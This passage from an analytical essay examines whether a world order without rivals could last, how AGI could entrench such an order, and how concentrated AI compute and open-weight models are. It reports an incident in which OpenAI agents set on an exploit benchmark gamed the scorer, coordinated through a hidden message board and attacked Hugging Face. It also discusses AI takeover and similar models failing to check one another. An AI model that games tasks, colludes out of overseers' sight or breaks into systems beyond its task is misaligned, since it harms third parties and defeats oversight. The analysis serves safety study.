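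Growth from within is also slow. China needed about thirty years from the Soviet collapse, and more than forty from the start of its reforms, to become even a partial counterweight. By contrast, Qin conquered its last six rivals in nine years, and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. The flanking powers were useful to Europe because they were already strong when a war began, although they still took months or years to deploy that strength. Growth from within can gradually correct an imbalance if the leading state leaves other states room to develop, but it can't rescue a coalition that is already losing a war.

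## Would a single world order with nothing outside it last?

Nobody has observed a world order with nothing outside it, so evidence about how long one might last has to come from smaller empires. Few of them survived for more than several centuries, and much of what ended them could also happen in a closed world. This suggests a closed world order would eventually fall too. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove the remaining causes of collapse, in which case the history of empires would be weak evidence.

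### How dominant orders have ended

Dominant orders have ended in at least six ways, often several at once. The examples in the table come from general history.

| Way of ending | Example | What closure would change |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest from outside | The Mongols completed their conquest of Song China in 1279 | Removes it |
| Comparison with a better-off outside | East Germans could watch West German television before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 | Removes foreign comparisons, though people could still compare regions or remember better times |
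| Succession crisis | Alexander's generals fought over his empire after he died in 323 BCE | Leaves it in place |
| Revolt | Rebels drove the Mongol rulers from most of China in 1368 | Leaves it in place, but rebels lose foreign help and refuge |
| Secession | Most of Spain's mainland American colonies broke away between 1810 and 1825 | Leaves it in place, and a successful secession creates a new outside |
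| Loss of administrative capacity | From the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs lost control of their provinces and the taxes from them | Leaves it in place, and may make it worse |

A world order with nothing outside it could not be conquered from outside. It could still end through revolt or secession, but both would be harder. The American rebels won at Yorktown in 1781 with the help of a French army and fleet. Rebels against a single world order would have no foreign allies and would have to fight with whatever they could seize from it.

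A government without rivals has less reason to stay efficient. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, a review of theories about how states grew, discusses the idea that warfare between groups favours larger and better organised societies. If that is right, a world order would have grown under a pressure that ended when it defeated its last rival. Qin fell to revolts about fifteen years after it defeated the last rival state and unified China.

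### How long empires have lasted

In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) studied the lifespans of empires over more than three thousand years. His sample contained 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. He found that the lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, in which the risk of collapse doesn't depend on age. Under this distribution, an empire that has lasted 300 years is as likely to fall in the next year as one that has lasted ten.

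Given an average lifespan of 220 years, the chance that an empire survives for *t* years is e^(−t/220). Its risk of ending in any given year is about 0.45%. Half of all empires end within about 150 years, and only about 1% last a thousand.

All of these empires had something outside them, so the data can't show directly how much longer they would have lasted without it. A rough calculation can show how much of the risk of collapse closure would have to remove to extend an empire's life by a given amount. It assumes that each cause of collapse adds its own share to the yearly risk, and that closure removes some of that risk without affecting the rest.

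| Share of the yearly risk removed | Average lifespan | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 years | 1% |
| Half | 440 years | 10% |
| Nine-tenths | 2,200 years | 63% |
| 99% | 22,000 years | 96% |

Nobody knows what share of the risk of collapse comes from outside, partly because the causes overlap. Ming China fell in 1644 to rebels and then to invaders, after years of famine and unpaid troops, and a historian could reasonably blame any of these. But closure would have to remove most of the risk before a world order had a good chance of lasting a thousand years. Even if it removed 99%, the order would almost certainly not last a million years.

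Other researchers disagree about whether empires age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, also found an exponential distribution of lifespans, with a typical time-scale of about 300 years, but his model suggests that long-lived empires behave differently from short-lived ones and shrink over the last fifth of their lives. The website Resilience reports a survival analysis of two databases, larger than the earlier sample, in which the risk that a state would end rose for two centuries and then stayed high. The risk would be expected to rise if something inside states wears out, such as their ability to collect taxes, which closure would not prevent. It could also rise because neighbours gradually copied an empire's methods, and closure would prevent that.

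A world order with human rulers would also face many successions. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg examined the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Reigns ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. At that rate, the average reign is about 14 years, and a thousand years would include about 70 successions. If each had a 1% chance of destroying the order, the order would have about an even chance of surviving them all.

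### Kant on decay and Carneiro on unification

Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace*, an essay from the 1790s, that a world monarchy would decay from within. He held that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that if one power absorbed all the others, it would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, despite the danger of war between them. Differences of language and religion gave peoples a pretext for war, but he hoped that as culture developed they would reach a peace based on balance and vigorous competition. He contrasted this with the peace that despotism creates "on the graveyard of freedom".

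Kant mainly feared how a single world order would come into being. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a study of his political thought, links the danger of despotism to a "state of states" established by coercion. A federation that peoples joined freely might avoid that danger.

The argument that law weakens with distance was strong when a letter from Madrid took months to reach Peru. It is weaker now that a government can send instructions anywhere instantly and keep records on everyone. But fast communication solves only part of the problem, because officials may still be dishonest and subjects may still be unwilling to obey.

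The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro thought that history was moving towards the world state that Kant feared. His 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, began with a puzzle from his fieldwork in Brazil. The Kuikuru, who lived in an independent village of about 145 people, farmed more productively than the Inca, who had an empire of about ten million. Productive farming therefore could not be enough to create a state. Carneiro argued that a defeated village in the Amazon could move to another part of the forest. On the coast of Peru, people farmed narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so the losers had to stay and submit. Villages there became chiefdoms and then kingdoms. Carneiro called this confinement circumscription, and it amounts to a closed system the size of a valley.

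Carneiro estimated that around 1500 BCE the world had about half a million independent political units, most of them villages. By 2005 it had 193. He called the trend irresistible and expected it to end in a world state, though only after "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". His figures imply that the number halved about every 310 years. At that pace it would reach one in roughly 2,350 years.

The number of political units has not fallen steadily, however. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of the sizes of cities and empires since the Bronze Age, accepts the long trend towards larger units but notes that the number of smaller ones has grown in recent centuries, partly because of decolonisation. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a cycle in which one large power emerges and then declines, occasionally after growing larger than any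 earlier power in the same system. If that pattern continued, a world state would eventually decline too.

Carneiro's trend shows only that political units have merged, not that the largest ones last. His example of Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, shows why they might not. Its paramount chief left conquered chiefs in office because it was convenient, and in the sixteenth century one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, dealt with the same problem by replacing local chiefs with his brothers and sons. A world government would also need reliable people in every region, far more than a family could supply.

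### Could an order survive without a rival?

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, offered a different reason to expect political unification. He defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He argued that people and groups struggle to make others recognise them as equals, and that without a government above them this leads to war. Meanwhile, weapons become more destructive, and technology makes it possible to organise larger states. He thought these pressures would move the world from a system of states to a society of states, then a world society, then collective security, and finally a world state. He guessed that the process would take 100 to 200 years, but his argument did not depend on the date.

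Wendt answered the objection that a political community needs outsiders to define itself against. He replied that the people of a world state could define themselves against their own violent past. Western Europeans did something like this after 1945, when they built common institutions partly in reaction to two World Wars. They also feared the Soviet Union, so their experience doesn't show whether memory alone would be enough. In Wendt's theory, a more direct reason to expect stability is that a state that recognised everyone equally would give people less cause to rebel.

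Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to Wendt calling a world state "inevitable", arguing that very little apart from death is beyond human will. That objection also applies to how long a world state would last, because people who are free not to build one are also free to dismantle it. Wendt (2015) was still defending his claim in a talk twelve years after he made it.

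The economist Bryan Caplan worried that a world state would last. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he looked at how the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had ended. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and later leaders lost faith in the system. Caplan thought the existence of richer, freer countries contributed to this loss of faith. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no better-off neighbour to weaken its leaders' faith, so it could stagnate for centuries without anyone having a clear idea of what they were missing. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

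Caplan is persuasive about the Soviet Union's last years, when officials knew how far they had fallen behind the West, but less so about the 1950s. Stalin's successors had a domestic reason to relax the terror, because they had feared for their own lives under him. When a world government's first dictator died, his successors would have a similar reason to relax its rule. Caplan recognised succession as a major weakness and suggested that technologies such as life extension might overcome it.

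The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" covers both Wendt's world state and Caplan's. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or an AI system that had taken control. Bostrom left open whether a singleton would be good or bad. It could end wars and arms races, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. The definition also doesn't specify how long a singleton lasts, so the physicist Jess Riedel added that an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time.

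### How AI could remove the internal causes of collapse

Riedel developed this idea with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. They argued that an institution built on AGI could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. Most of the world's economic and military powers would first have to agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Their argument therefore assumes something close to closure, which addresses the outside causes of collapse, and relies on AGI to address the internal ones.

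In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a global hegemon that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The hegemon trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or designs all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places so that one disaster can't destroy every copy. Other AI systems in the government keep learning and may drift from their original goals, so the hegemon periodically reloads the first AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution meant.

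Software does not age, so a regime led by software would not face regular succession crises. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that in the 1950s Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

AGI would also make revolt and secession less likely. Rebellions often succeed when soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd, as they did in Petrograd in February 1917, and robots built to obey would not refuse. MacAskill adds that most beings alive after AGI will probably be AI systems, and that their makers could choose what those systems want. A dictator might not need to watch his subjects if he had designed them to support him. Copying AI systems would also solve Powhatan's problem, because a government could put the same loyal official in every province.

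New technology might eventually stop disturbing the order as well. MacAskill suggests that a society could eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover. After that, no new invention could upset the distribution of power the way gunpowder and steam did.

MacAskill points out that rulers might be able to change an order but never want to, although the word "lock-in" suggests that nobody can leave. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, under which lock-in happens when uncertainty falls sharply about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, uses a looser definition that counts a feature that stays stable for centuries, and some ancient empires lasted that long without AI.

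### Where the argument could fail

The plan requires the hegemon to give an AGI exactly the goals the hegemon intends. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, and the AGI that enforces a constitution may interpret it differently from the people who wrote it, even if they think it is clear. If the AGI ended up with goals that no human had chosen, the order might still last just as long. MacAskill thinks that if AI systems took control from humanity, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own.

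Stored copies protect better against accidental corruption than against flaws they all share. Suppose five copies vote on every decision, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted. The chance that three or more are corrupted and can outvote the rest is about one in 100,000. But if all five share a flaw from their original training, voting will not help because they will all make the same mistake. An enemy who found a way to deceive one copy could also deceive the others.

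Reloading the original AGI has a similar weakness. After 500 years, it would know nothing about the current world and would need a briefing before it could judge whether the current systems were following the constitution. Those systems would probably write the briefing. The hegemon could keep independent archives, but it would then need a way to protect them too.

Outside powers could also reappear. A signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so a distant settlement could change its allegiance years before the central government knew. The government might prevent this by sending copies of its own AGI with the settlers, but it would depend on those copies staying loyal without supervision. MacAskill also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth were wiped out. If he is right, even a world order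 might have a very remote outside power.

Lock-in also does not strictly require a single order. MacAskill notes that one country could use the same method at home to keep its regime indefinitely if it could hold on to a share of global power. This would be easier if defence became much stronger than attack. Two countries could also have AGI enforce a permanent treaty between them if each could verify the other's systems. Several orders might then last side by side, each an outside power to the others but unable to change them.

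Claims about millions of years are very hard to test. To have an even chance of lasting one million years, an order would need a yearly risk of collapse of about one in 1.4 million, roughly 6,600 times lower than the average in Arbesman's sample. No trial could show in advance that a government had achieved this. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen, though he thinks a global hegemon is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI.

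MacAskill (2025) argues in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a new order might not need such reliability at the start, because a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. For example, a world government that was secure for a decade could use that time to develop technology that kept it secure for a century.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If an order began with the same risk of collapse as the empires in Arbesman's sample and halved that risk every century, it would have about a 63% chance of surviving the first hundred years and about a 40% chance of never collapsing. The chance of lasting for ever is that high because the later risks shrink so quickly, and it would be zero if the risk stayed constant.

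The result holds only if the risk keeps falling. An order that reduced its yearly risk to one in 100,000 but no further would have only an even chance of lasting another 70,000 years.

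## How much of the world's AI could act as an outside reserve today?

Some of the world's AI could act as an outside reserve today, but less than the number of companies and models suggests. If an American government or company used AI to seek dominance, the main reserve would be China, which has its own developers, chip industry and nuclear weapons but only about a seventh as much AI computing hardware as the United States. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would be hard for a hegemon to take away, but they trail the best models by several months and need hardware to run on. Having many rival developers offers less protection against misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, because different developers' models may share the same faults.

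The four tests of an outside reserve (control, strength, timing and willingness) work differently for a state or company than for misaligned AI systems. A state or company controls AI through law, ownership and supply, for example by ordering a data centre to drop a customer or by stopping a shipment of chips. Misaligned systems would start without legal authority, so they would have to gain control by breaking into machines, deceiving people or winning over other AI systems. A government may stay out of a struggle because its losses from fighting would be too great. An AI system might stay out, or join the misaligned systems, because its training had given it aims similar to theirs.

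### Who controls the chips?

Compute, the hardware and processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, is the easiest part of AI to count. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries. American firms own part of that too, since the large US cloud companies often build data centres abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

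Ownership is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so one government has legal authority over most of the world's supply.

The companies that build frontier models (the most capable at a given date) often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

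| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Anthropic rents chips from Google and, more recently, from SpaceX, and both companies have their own frontier developers. A developer that rents from a competitor could lose its compute when it most needs to oppose that competitor. Five competing developers therefore amount to fewer than five independent reserves against a dominant company, and they may not be reserves at all against the American government.

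The five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents in total. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the world total at around 20 million about five months later. Much of the rest recommends adverts, improves search results or serves cloud customers, and its owners could in principle turn it to other uses. But those owners are largely the same few companies, and Josh You adds that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

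China is a partly separate centre. Its own government, not the US government, has authority over its developers, and in the past year Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate Huawei's position. China passes the control test better than any other candidate, but its strength is more doubtful. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

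Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China has therefore built part of its reserve through a channel the United States is trying to close. Chips are not used up the way fuel is, so a complete cut-off of deliveries would weaken China over years rather than weeks, but China would fall further behind with each new generation of chips.

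The United States also depends on other countries. The steps of chip production are spread across different countries, and no country could take over all of them without a large temporary loss of output. The United States is therefore exposed to disruptions in chip supply, though Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed. Taiwan, which has the most advanced factories, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines those factories need, could in theory resist a hegemon by withholding supplies. But both rely on American military protection, which limits their freedom to refuse Washington.

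### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company that has published a model's weights can't recall them. Anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy, alter it and run it where the developer can't see. This helps a model pass the control test, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it mainly as a risk because it also lets people remove safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured the strength of open-weight models in one area, hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty, and also tested them on simulated networks. In one of these networks, an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a company's systems, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks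 as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6–10 months through most of 2025.

The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates of about three to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an independent tracker by yaroslavvb, gives 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 on an index that combines several benchmarks.

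| Date of reading | What the test covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | Several benchmarks combined (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
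| October 2026 | Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The later figures are larger, but the tests differ too much to show that the gap is growing. All the figures may also be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have less chance to prepare for. It finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight.

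A lag measured this way also gives only the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, not how long today's best model will stay ahead. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

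Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made the open models in these tests, are all Chinese companies, so open-weight models and China are not two separate reserves. If those companies stopped publishing, either because the Chinese government told them to or because they wanted the revenue, users elsewhere would keep the old models but fall further behind every month. A would-be hegemon can also download the published models, so publication helps weaker actors only if they would otherwise have had worse ones.

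### What is a lag of a few months worth?

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times the follower's. With a four-month lag, the leader is 2 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
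| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The range of doubling times is based on figures in a study for the RAND Corporation (Sytsma, 2026). *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses an estimate that recent improvements in AI software have been worth a doubling of compute about every six months. It suggests that if AI systems took over AI research, they could speed this up three to six times, to a doubling every month or two. At that pace, a lag that looks harmless today could leave a follower badly outclassed.

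This assumes the lag stays the same while everything else accelerates. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong defends a similar assumption, arguing that leaks, spying and ordinary copying happen at human speed and so would not become a hundred times faster just because the leader's research did. But some copying doesn't depend much on human speed. A follower can train its model on a leader's outputs, a method called distillation, and its own AI systems can help. To keep the gap at a factor of 2 while the doubling time fell from four months to one, the follower would also have to cut its lag from four months to one. That might be possible for software, but copying data would not let a follower build a chip factory four times faster.

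Power also depends on more than AI capability. A model with 16 times the effective compute behind it would not give its owner an army 16 times as strong, and it could not by itself remove a rival's nuclear weapons. In some contests a weaker model is good enough. Epoch researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A defender with a model of that quality might deter or disrupt a stronger opponent without having an equally capable model.

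Power can also be more unequal than the lag suggests. A country with a model as good as the leader's but a seventh of the chips can run only about a seventh as many copies. It would then have fewer systems doing research, defending networks and designing weapons.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country with a large lead in AI could grow its economy until every other economy was tiny by comparison, in which case it might not need to conquer anyone. Under ordinary growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AGI could do both mental and physical work, a country could use its output to create more labour, and that labour to produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the largest economy would grow fastest.

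Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units and grows at 5% a year. A rival with 40 units then starts at 3.3%. After ten years they have 120 and 60, so the larger bloc's share has risen only from 60% to 67%. After 18 years they have 600 and 100, and after 19 they have 1,200 and 109, which gives the larger bloc 92%. Its output becomes infinite in year 20, so the equation can't hold for that long, but it shows how the larger bloc's share can rise slowly for years and then quickly.

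Trade weakens the argument because the countries left behind can form their own trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it if those countries traded with one another and had the same technology. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

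Such a bloc would have to cut off everyone else, which would do the bloc some harm, and its members would have reason to worry about being cut off next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or enforceable promises might keep the group together.

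Davidson finds the spread of technology the strongest objection. Rivals can hire people, steal designs, take products apart and train models on the leader's outputs. He notes that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems easier to build. Most factories and workers are also outside the United States. If American AI systems taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, those robots would be in Germany and could build more there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block very profitable sales by American companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks the most likely version is that an American-led bloc outgrows authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on chip exports.

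Space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country were ahead when it became possible to collect the rest, it could claim most of that energy. Mackinder's closed world would then have free territory again, but the dominant state would be best placed to take it.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he calls unlikely but plausible. He supposes that the company has a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. It would have to double its capital every month for nine months to pass everyone else before a rival caught up. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later added that faster progress in AI software would make the scenario more plausible.

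Sytsma's model helps show how much depends on self-accelerating progress. It tracks the gaps in technology, AI use and hardware between two competing economies over 20 years. Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with different assumptions. The economies converged in about 20% of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39–62% of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and the speed of investment.

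These percentages depend on how often the model assumes that better AI directly speeds up further AI progress, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the number for this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where positive values mean a speedup, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed one. By a rough calculation from his totals, about 78% of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The model also leaves out alliances against the leader.

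Self-acceleration also affects whether late help would work. Sytsma took the runs that were heading for a hundredfold gap and had the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the runs without self-accelerating progress, but in only 6% of the runs with it.

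Nobody has yet shown that AI progress can keep accelerating itself. AI systems already help with AI research, but research also needs chips, and You expects the top developers' growth to depend increasingly on how fast the world can make them. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The open-weight readings also show that rivals have stayed within months of a fast-moving frontier, though they are better evidence about software than about hardware, where the leader's advantage is much larger and copying is slower. The case for one country outgrowing the rest is therefore weak at today's pace, but would be much stronger if AI progress began to sustain its own acceleration and the leader kept its advantage in chips.

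### Would rival developers' models fail independently?

A reserve against misaligned AI would need at least some capable systems that did not share the misalignment. Tests of ordinary mistakes give some reason to doubt that today's AI could supply them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design made more similar mistakes, as did larger and more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

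Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, which can make them look more alike than they are, so the study used a measure that corrects for this. It also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A model from one company may therefore be a poor check on a similar model from another.

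The similarity extends to questions that have no right answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different models often gave very similar replies. When 25 models each wrote many metaphors about time, most of the results compared it to a river or a weaver.

None of these studies tested whether models would share a hostile aim. Choosing the same wrong quiz answer or the same tired metaphor is very different from joining an attack. But the likely causes of similar mistakes could also produce similar aims. Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. This last practice, called distillation, helps a follower keep up with the leader, but it may also make the follower's model less independent.

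Rival models would share fewer flaws than copies of a single AGI, but even a partly shared risk makes it much more likely that they would all fail together. Suppose three systems each have a 10% chance of siding with a takeover. If the chances are independent, all three will do so one time in 1,000. If half of each system's risk comes from a flaw they all share, all three will do so at least 5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often. Adding a fourth system with the same flaw would not bring the joint risk below 5%.

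Shared flaws among AI models matter less when the would-be hegemon is a state. A Chinese model that makes the same mistakes as an American one can still serve China, as long as the Chinese government controls it and China's opponent can't use those flaws to compromise it.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks) run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident showed how large numbers of AI systems from one developer can end up acting together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

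OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program using a particular flaw, and meant each agent to work alone. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of each other's activity. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there by creating folders with text in their names. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

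Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the passwords that counted as proof of success. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the passwords, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might help the others. They searched for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face, and on 11 July about 700 of them helped attack it. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one called it malicious and declined to take part, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

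The number of agents running is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent actors. The 1,200 agents had almost the same training and often faced the same problem, and once they could communicate, most of them acted as a group. But the figure of 700 out of 1,200 can't be used as the rate at which OpenAI agents in general would join an attack, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and the ones that found the board were mostly those already looking for ways around the rules.

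The incident provides much less evidence about rival developers' systems. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol accounted for about a tenth of the transcripts from agents that used the board but only about a twentieth of the attackers. It may have been less inclined to join, or its runs may just have taken place at different times. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which other developers may or may not do. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the habit is probably not unique to OpenAI. An incident involving a single developer can't settle whether agents from competing developers would cooperate with one another.

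The investigation itself had the problem of similar models checking one another. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they used copies of Sol to analyse them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

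Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model that OpenAI did not control, in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model served as a small outside reserve because it came from a different developer in another country, was available at once and was good enough to be useful. People also controlled the machines. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the internal model. That control was incomplete because by then some agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store, and they went on to compromise more of the company's systems after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

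## Can power be divided inside a single AI order well enough to replace an outside check?

The arrangements that governments and AI companies had in place by December 2026 could not replace an outside check. Most let someone inspect an AI developer and report problems, but gave nobody outside the company the power to stop it. Some proposals would give several governments or institutions a veto, and the members of at least one large union in history restrained one another for about seventy years. But the strongest member of an order can take over the vetoes meant to limit it, and AI could make this easier because rulers would need fewer people to work and fight for them.

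### Deudney's alternative to anarchy and hierarchy

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure wherever nothing restrains violence. This is true both under anarchy, where no government keeps neighbours from attacking one another, and under a complete hierarchy, where nobody can keep the government from attacking its subjects. Deudney cites John Locke, who thought it much worse to face one man who commands 100,000 others than 100,000 separate men.

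Deudney's alternative is "negarchy", in which the parts of an order can block one another and no part can command the whole. Suppose several states set up a common government to run their foreign policy and settle their disputes, so they no longer have to arm against one another. Each state keeps some of its own soldiers and tax revenue, and has a vote on what the common government does. If one state attacks another, the rest can act through the common government. If the common government tries to rule the states, they can withhold votes, money and soldiers. *Deudney* (2008), a blogger's reading notes on his book, quotes him as calling this "balances all the way up and down".

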